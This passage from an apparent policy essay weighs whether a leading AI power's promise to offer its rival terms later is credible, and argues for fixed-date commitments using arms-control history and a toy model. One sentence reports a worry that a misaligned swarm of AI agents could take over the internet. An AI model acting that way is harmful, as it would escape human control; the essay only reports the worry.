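*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a staff report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, treats Anthropic's *2028* paper as lobbying. It argues that Anthropic charges far more than DeepSeek and wants the government to hold back its cheaper competitors. It summarizes Anthropic's preferred future as one in which the United States dominates the rules, and it mentions no terms for China. Anthropic barely mentions any either, and its announcement of the paper warns that there is "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". A Chinese reader could easily conclude that the United States means to settle those conditions before it offers anything.

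Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI has also been poorly received. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, recalls his predictions of cured diseases and doubled lifespans, then cites a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. To anyone who believes the warning, accepting a share in the benefits of American AI would also mean exposure to American surveillance.

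Academic writing is more measured. The Fudan analysts took Bessent to mean that America was negotiating from strength. But they also concluded that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as an equal competitor for the first time, although Bessent had stressed the American lead in the same interview. They call chip policy the most easily verified test of both countries' sincerity. The new chip controls in November would count against the United States on that test.

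Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, objects to the American language of "winning the AI race". She argues that the two countries' ability to manage shared risks matters more than which of them leads. They may also disagree about whether the race can be won at all. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts the Trump administration's belief that it can with a Chinese view closer to a contest that a country can lead but never finish. If Chinese leaders don't think the race has an end, they would take a promise to offer terms after winning it to mean that the terms will never come.

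Scholars at Chinese universities know that officials will read their work, and the Fudan and Tsinghua pieces appeared in English for foreign readers. The pieces are good evidence of what Beijing is comfortable with foreigners hearing, but weaker evidence of what its leaders say to each other.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

The United States has made a promise of this kind before. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to protect the country from ballistic missiles. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, feared that a working defence would allow the Americans to strike first. Reagan responded by offering to share the defence with the Soviets.

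Reagan repeated the offer when he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that afternoon, he was ready to agree at once to a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defense as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he was sorry, but he could not take this seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution".

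Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev answered that he didn't think the president knew what the project contained. He seems to have thought that Reagan might be sincere but that the United States still wouldn't share the benefits. This is the case of a leader who doesn't know what the country will want later.

The next morning Reagan argued that sharing would be in America's own interest, because a technology that everybody had would not threaten anyone. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) shows that Gorbachev kept asking instead for both countries to commit for ten years not to withdraw from the treaty that restricted missile defences, and for SDI research to stay in the laboratory during that time. That would have limited the American programme while the two sides were cutting their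 missiles, instead of giving the Soviets a share of it afterwards. Gorbachev also remarked that he might not be able to make the same proposals in a year or so, and Reagan said that he was in the same situation.

Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik without an agreement. Gorbachev said afterwards that before making deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals, each side needed a guarantee that the other would not develop a weapon that gave it superiority (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

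Reagan offered more than the win-first plans do, since he was willing to sign a treaty immediately. Gorbachev judged the offer by what America was already refusing to sell, and Chinese officials can do the same. They may doubt that a country that won't sell them its best chips will one day share superintelligence. Aschenbrenner could answer that America has to withhold the chips now to gain the lead that makes the offer possible. That may be true, but a leader that never meant to share would also withhold them.

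The case is limited as evidence. SDI never produced the shield Reagan imagined, so nobody found out whether his successors would have shared it. Gorbachev also had a reason to exaggerate his doubts, because he was trying to restrict the programme. And his disbelief did not prevent every agreement. In December 1987, while still disagreeing about SDI, the two leaders signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, with inspections. Gorbachev could sign it without trusting a promise about technology that did not yet exist.

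### The same promise from a leading China

Suppose the positions were reversed. China is eight months ahead, produces 25 times as much AI computing power as the United States and does not let Americans buy its best chips. A prominent Chinese executive writes that China should first make sure it wins, then promise not to interfere in American affairs and to share the benefits, provided that America accepts Chinese safety rules.

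It is hard to imagine anyone in Washington cancelling a data centre because China promised not to interfere with other countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers whether a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone. He answers that the history of such dictators "is not pretty" and that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". Yet he expects China to accept the same promise from America that he would not rely on from China.

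Americans would probably respond much as China has, by building faster, securing their own chips and looking for allies. Some would want to attack. A former American official has already suggested considering strikes on Chinese data centres while America is ahead.

A supporter of the win-first plan could object that the two promises are not equally good. The United States has a free press, independent courts and a Congress that argues in public, which make it harder for a president to break a promise secretly. Reagan made a similar argument in Reykjavik when he reminded Gorbachev that America could have dictated to the world after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but had not. Americans can reasonably prefer an American lead for this reason, but the promise has to convince Chinese leaders. They have read proposals to use AI to bring democracy to China, and they know that an election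 could replace the president who made the promise.

If China led in AI, an American negotiator would probably ask, as Gorbachev did, for limits on the leader's programme that began at once and lasted for a stated number of years.

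## What a commitment to a fixed date could change

A leader that wants its rival to believe it will make an offer later could make a fixed-date commitment, which binds it to make a stated offer by a stated date, whatever its lead is then. If Washington promised in 2026 to present certain terms to Beijing by January 2029, it could not postpone them on the ground that it was not yet far enough ahead. It could still break the promise, and by 2029 it might have good reasons to.

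### Promises worth making but not worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how a sensible government gets into this position. It describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, dams cost less than the flood damage would, so the government builds them. People expect this, so they build despite the announcement.

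A plan is time-inconsistent if it includes a step that looks best today but will no longer be best when the time comes to take it. The government in this story makes the best available choice at each point, without lying, yet it ends up with both the houses and the dams. Patents have the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everybody copy it. Patents work because a law fixes their length in years and courts enforce it. The problem also affects taxes and interest rates, according to the Nobel Prize (2018) website, and work on it helped Kydland and Prescott win the economics prize in 2004.

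The leader's promise to its rival has the same weakness, so a leader that keeps its freedom to choose later cannot get the full benefit of the promise now.

Thomas Schelling worked on bargaining in the 1950s, after five years of negotiating foreign and military aid. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later note on that work, repeats its main idea, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its opponent has more reason to give way. Negotiators usually bind themselves to avoid giving too much. A leader with a growing lead would have to bind itself not to ask for too much, which is less natural but works for the same reason.

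### What a date is worth in the toy example

In the toy example, a leader that faces a yearly risk of 5 percent and has promised nothing waits until year 3 and expects 0.807 of everything at stake. Suppose it promises instead to make its offer in year 2, and this cuts the yearly risk to 2 percent, because a rival that expects an acceptable deal soon has less reason to attack. The leader then expects

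0.98² × 0.889 = 0.854.

The rival also does better. If a disaster would ruin both sides, its expected share rises from 5.0 percent to 10.7 percent, so it has something to lose by attacking before the date.

Nobody knows how much a promise would reduce the risk, but the reduction need not be large. Making the offer in year 2 was already almost as good for the leader as making it in year 3, so a promise to make it in year 2 benefits the leader if it brings the yearly risk below 4.7 percent. A promise to make the offer in year 1 would not benefit the leader even if the risk disappeared, because the leader's share would be only 0.800.

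When year 2 arrives, the leader has survived the danger the promise was meant to reduce, and it can reconsider the question.

| What the leader does in year 2 | Yearly risk from then on | When it makes the offer | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | – | Year 2 | 0.889 |
| Breaks it, and the rival stays calm | 2% | Year 4 | 0.931 |
| Breaks it, and the old risk returns | 5% | Year 3 | 0.894 |
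| Breaks it, and the rival becomes more dangerous than before | 8% | Year 3 | 0.866 |

If the old risk returns, the leader gains only half a percentage point by breaking its word, and any small penalty at home or abroad would cancel that. The leader loses if the rival's reaction pushes the risk above 5.6 percent. But if the rival stays calm, the leader gains more than four points by delaying. Whether the leader keeps its promise therefore depends a good deal on whether the rival would notice a breach. A fixed date helps because the rival can easily tell when it has passed.

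A leader that will soon be able to impose its terms is harder to hold to its promise. If it could impose them from year 3, losing 3 percent of the total by doing so, waiting one more year would be worth 0.922 even if the risk returned to its old level. The leader would then keep its promise only if breaking it raised the risk above 8.4 percent. So the date has to come well before the leader can impose its terms, or something other than the rival's anger has to enforce it.

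The promise also does not reduce the danger that the leader loses control of its own AI, because the leader keeps building until the date. If that danger made up four of the original five percentage points of risk, a promise that removed all risk of attack would still leave a yearly risk of 4 percent. The leader would expect 0.819, hardly more than without the promise.

### Who decides that the moment has come

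The promise could depend on an undated condition, on a measurable level of AI capability, or on the calendar.

| Trigger | Example | Who judges | Can the rival check? | Can the promiser move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated condition | The leader is decisively ahead | The leader | No | Yes, without admitting it |
| Capability threshold | A score on a named test, or an amount of computing used in training | Whoever runs the test or inspects the data centre | Only with access to the leader's best systems | Partly, by choosing what to test and when |
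| Calendar date | 1 January 2029 | Nobody has to | Yes | Only in public |

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, from rules that specify in advance different responses to different circumstances. A calendar date is a rigid rule of the first kind, and a capability threshold is a flexible rule of the second. A promise that depends on being "decisively ahead" leaves the leader almost as free as no promise would, even though it resembles a flexible rule.

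If a commitment depends on a capability test instead of a fixed date, a leader that wants more time can keep its most capable model away from the test, or argue that the test no longer measures anything important. The case for a flexible rule like this is that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so it looks better suited to AI than a date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could serve as a trigger, but only if somebody both governments trust could make that comparison.

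Computing power is easier to measure, but the same amount produces a more capable model each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 to train. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match that model within the limit after about 15 months. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

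A rival can easily tell when a fixed date has arrived. The leader can postpone the date, but it has to do so openly and explain why. A date doesn't settle what the offer will contain, so the leader could meet its deadline with terms that no rival would accept. The commitment therefore has to include the terms.

### Two promises by OpenAI

In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

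The two years in OpenAI's Charter are part of a forecast, not a deadline. OpenAI decides whether the other project has the right values, takes safety seriously enough and is close to success, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as a stated purpose, and in October 2026 it shared the top of Epoch AI's index with OpenAI. OpenAI kept competing, though people can disagree about whether the situation was anywhere near the Charter's condition.

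The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer principles do not repeat the promise. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before it goes further. He also writes that OpenAI may change its operating principles and will be transparent when it does. The company has not formally withdrawn its promise to stop and assist, and nobody can show that the company has broken it. If a leader promised to negotiate once it was far enough ahead, a rival government could likewise spend years unable to show that the promise had been broken, even though no talks had begun.

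Microsoft was in a better position to insist on clarity. Under its contract with OpenAI, it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the attempts to define that point in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Charter's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was too vague for a contract. According to documents reported by The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for the earliest investors. In October 2025 they assigned an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

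On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a licence to its models and products through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

Microsoft and OpenAI ended up using dates instead of a written definition of AGI, a sum of money or a panel of judges. The change was part of a larger bargain, in which OpenAI also gained the right to sell through other cloud providers and a cap on its payments, so the difficulty of recognising AGI may not have been the main reason for it. Courts can also enforce a contract between two American companies, but no court could make the United States keep a promise to China. Still, Microsoft and OpenAI chose a trigger that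 required no judgement even though they knew far more about each other's work than Beijing knows about American laboratories.

Governments could borrow an idea from the 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until a panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A leader could likewise promise to offer a deal by January 2029, or as soon as its AI crossed a named threshold if that happened earlier. The rival would then get an early offer if the leader's AI improved suddenly, and would get one by January 2029 even if the two sides were still arguing about the threshold.

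### NATO's decision of December 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach the capitals of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. At the same meeting they backed an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles. The offer was open at once, and 1983 was when the new missiles would begin to arrive if there was no agreement.

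NATO kept to its date, and the first missiles arrived in November 1983. By then Ronald Reagan had replaced Jimmy Carter, Helmut Kohl had replaced Helmut Schmidt in West Germany, and very large crowds had protested against the deployment. A president who wants a commitment to outlast an election could take some encouragement from this. Several governments had made the promise together, so any government that backed out would have had to explain itself to the others.

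The date did not produce a deal in time. Formal negotiations began only in November 1981, and Moscow had good reason to wait and see whether Western protesters would stop the deployment without any Soviet concession. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on these missiles four years later.

NATO's persistence probably contributed to the treaty, but so did Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and the state of the Soviet economy. NATO was also responding to a Soviet advantage in this class of missile, not postponing a settlement while its own lead grew. The episode is good evidence that democracies can keep a dated promise through a change of leaders, but weaker evidence that the side that is ahead would keep a promise to accept less than it could get, because NATO had promised to add weapons.

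### The test ban and the promises without a date

In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made one promise with a date and two without in the same document. The treaty had entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. The five recognised nuclear powers wanted it to become permanent. The other members agreed, and the conference adopted a set of principles that included these aims:

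| Aim | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests | No later than 1996 | The UN adopted the text in September 1996, but the treaty is not in force |
| Negotiate a ban on making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | None, only an "early conclusion" | Thirty years later, serious negotiations had still not begun |
| Reduce nuclear weapons and ultimately eliminate them | None | Large American and Russian cuts, but all five powers still have them |

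The date probably helped the test ban. The negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, and in August 1996 India blocked the text. With the deadline a few months away, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Supporters of the ban on weapons material had no deadline that could justify bypassing the Geneva negotiations in the same way.

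But diplomats had been negotiating the test ban since January 1994, and the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing. Governments readily put dates on promises they expect to keep, so the test ban may have had a date partly because it was easier to achieve. The ban on weapons material also faced an objection from Pakistan, which said it would freeze India's advantage in existing stocks. A country that trails in AI could object to a freeze in the same way, whatever its date.

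The deadline for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty applied only to finishing the text. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China both signed it in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Similarly, an AI leader that promises an offer by a certain date might keep that promise and still not reach a deal.

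The original treaty's expiry date may have been the more important one. The treaty's initial term ended in 1995, so the nuclear powers needed the other members' agreement to extend it and had to promise something in return. Once the treaty became permanent, the other members lost that leverage. A rival negotiating an AI agreement might therefore prefer one that both sides have to renew every few years to a permanent one accompanied by statements of good intent.

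### What could hold a leader to its date

The leader could settle the terms in advance. In the toy example, the promise might cut the yearly risk to 2 percent. The leader would then do at least as well as by waiting if the rival's share in year 2 is no more than 16 percent, and the rival would do at least as well if its share is more than about 5 percent. The two could sign any terms in that range now, and the leader would not need to estimate its own strength in year 2.

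The terms of an AI agreement are harder to specify than a percentage. Friedman lists what such an agreement would have to settle, including who keeps the technological lead, who gets access to frontier research, who sets capability thresholds and who inspects data centres with military links. A promise with a fixed date that leaves these matters open only commits the two governments to start negotiating them on that date. They could try to settle them before then, but the rival would want to know what happens if they fail.

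Legislation could make the promise harder to abandon. A treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, which is difficult to get, but Congress could also write a date into an ordinary law. For example, the law could let a particular export control expire in January 2029 unless Congress voted to renew it. A later government that wanted to delay would then need a majority in Congress, whereas it could delay an undated promise by doing nothing. A future Congress could repeal the law, but Chinese officials would see the repeal.

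American law could also slow the growth that makes delay attractive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without humans. Amodei intends this for safety, not as a promise to China, and he wants to maintain export controls. But if a law kept the American lead from growing explosively, an American president would gain less by delaying a deal another year.

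The leader could leave something valuable with a third party until it makes its offer. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement in January 1981, when neither trusted the other to act first. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, and Iran received its part after Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran. A leader in AI could put money or shares in its AI companies into a similar account. It could not deposit superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, and chips would be a poor deposit because they lose much of their value within a few years.

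In AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, China would put new data centres in Canada and the United States would put new ones in Mongolia, so that each country would have valuable computers within reach of the other's forces. If the agreement collapsed, each could deprive the other of those computers. Friedman objects that this might tempt somebody to seize or destroy the data centres during a false alarm. Nuclear missiles deter a first attack because they can survive it, whereas the data centres would be easy to lose. He also thinks the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land and does not account for their governments.

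Verification cannot force a leader to keep its promise, but if inspectors have no reliable way to check what chips are doing in January 2029, a president can fairly delay or refuse to sign. Friedman notes that *AI 2040* goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years, although its own assessment finds that core work has not started or is behind schedule. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly, so that the two countries have the option to cooperate later. This preparation would be useful even if nobody set a date, and a leader that meant to keep to one would have to start early.

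### Stalling, sudden progress and changes of government

A rival that knows when the offer will come may concede nothing before then and use the time to race. If it held the leader's advantage to 4:1 in year 2 instead of 8:1, the leader would expect only 0.768 from its promise, less than the 0.807 it hoped for by waiting. But the rival can also race if the promise has no date. If it held the leader's advantage to 8:1 in year 3, a leader that made its offer then would expect 0.762. Agreeing on the terms in advance would reduce the problem, because racing would no longer improve the rival's share. The rival might still race for other reasons, such as the fear that the leader would break its promise.

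AI could also advance so fast that the date comes too late. If capability doubled every four months, two years would bring six doublings on both sides. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* lists lack of time among the main obstacles to any AI arms control. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and a date in 2029 would not reassure anyone who shared this worry.

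Adding a threshold to the fixed date, as in the Microsoft contract, would help against sudden progress, provided that the rival could find out when the leader had crossed it. The two sides could also choose an earlier date, but in the toy example the leader would rather wait than promise an offer in year 1. A date early enough for the rival may therefore be too early for the leader.

A later government may withdraw from the agreement. The United States stayed in the missile-defence treaty for longer than the ten years that Gorbachev had requested at Reykjavik, but President George W. Bush left it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Russia cancelled its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods, a third party to settle disputes, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. A notice period doesn't stop a government from leaving,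 but it gives the other side time to respond while the gap between them is still close to what it expected. The faster AI is advancing, the longer the notice needs to be, and six months would bring much more change in AI than it did in missile defence.

Amodei's plan shows that a promise is much easier to keep when it depends on nobody else. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he writes that some had started work by November. His plan's global step asks democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible", and it has no date. That step is far harder, so nobody should expect it to move as fast, but without a date there is no way to tell whether it is late.

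### Agreeing now instead

Some people think any deal promised for later would come too late. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power outside monitored sites, and stop research that makes general AI more capable.

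Their case against waiting is partly technical. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so a later limit might come after someone has trained a dangerous one. Governments would then have to control every use of that system as well as new training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Chips also become harder to find as they spread, and states may build secret data centres once they understand the stakes. A leader that waits for a better deal could therefore find that nobody can enforce any deal.

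Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it. The toy example suggests how worried the leader would have to be. An immediate deal is worth 0.667 to the leader, who prefers it to a dated offer in year 2 only if the yearly risk stays above 13.4 percent even after the promise. Someone who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI could estimate the risk to be that high, because a promise to China does not remove that danger.

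Their treaty also contains a condition with no date. Its limits would last until researchers had, among other things, a record over several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An unclear condition benefits whichever side prefers what happens while it is in dispute. Under the treaty, the limits would stay in force while governments argued, whereas under win-first plans such as Aschenbrenner's, the United States would keep building.

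*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out AI Futures Project's preferred course, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan would let American and Chinese developers continue under joint supervision instead of halting for a long time. All their research would be open to each other, and they would pause when their AI is near the level of top human experts. Sharing research would keep either country's lead from compounding, which would remove much of the reason to break the agreement later. However, the leader would have to give up its advantage at the start, when it has the most reason to keep it.

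Friedman thinks Plan A assumes the hard part, which is getting two governments to agree on how to divide power between them. A shared fear of losing control of AI does not settle that question. He doubts that Washington would let China catch up, and he expects Beijing to see any agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment with better technology. He reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, with about a one-in-three chance of serious trouble before the pause, which comes six years after the agreement.

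*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, finds a similar gap in how the two countries would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The critic argues that countries sign agreements so that they have less to bargain over later. If relative strength decides each new dispute, a country that expects to become weaker has little reason to trust even a signed agreement.

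A member of AI Futures Project answered that open research and the ability to destroy each other's computers would improve on the present situation even without a better procedure, and invited the critic to suggest one. He also accepted that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the side in front. If China caught up, Beijing would need Plan A less, but Washington might become more willing to accept it. The plan's supporters therefore still need to give the leader a reason to sign while it is ahead, and they rely mainly on fear of what AI itself might do.

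A smaller agreement would require less of the leader. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States should keep competing with China while negotiating safeguards against catastrophic risks. They think China will develop very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because export controls can only delay it, so they see little sense in waiting for lasting American superiority. They want negotiations to start before China puts its full industrial strength into AI. As a precedent for verification, they cite the 1988 joint experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

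Friedman also favours starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and Scher and colleagues describe how governments could build up to their full treaty in stages. But the stages in the Scher plan would advance as political will increases, so a leader with a growing lead could stop at whichever stage suits it. The governments could instead set a date for every stage when they sign the first one. Washington would then know what it would give up at each stage before it agreed to anything, and Beijing could find out before the last stage whether Washington was keeping its word.
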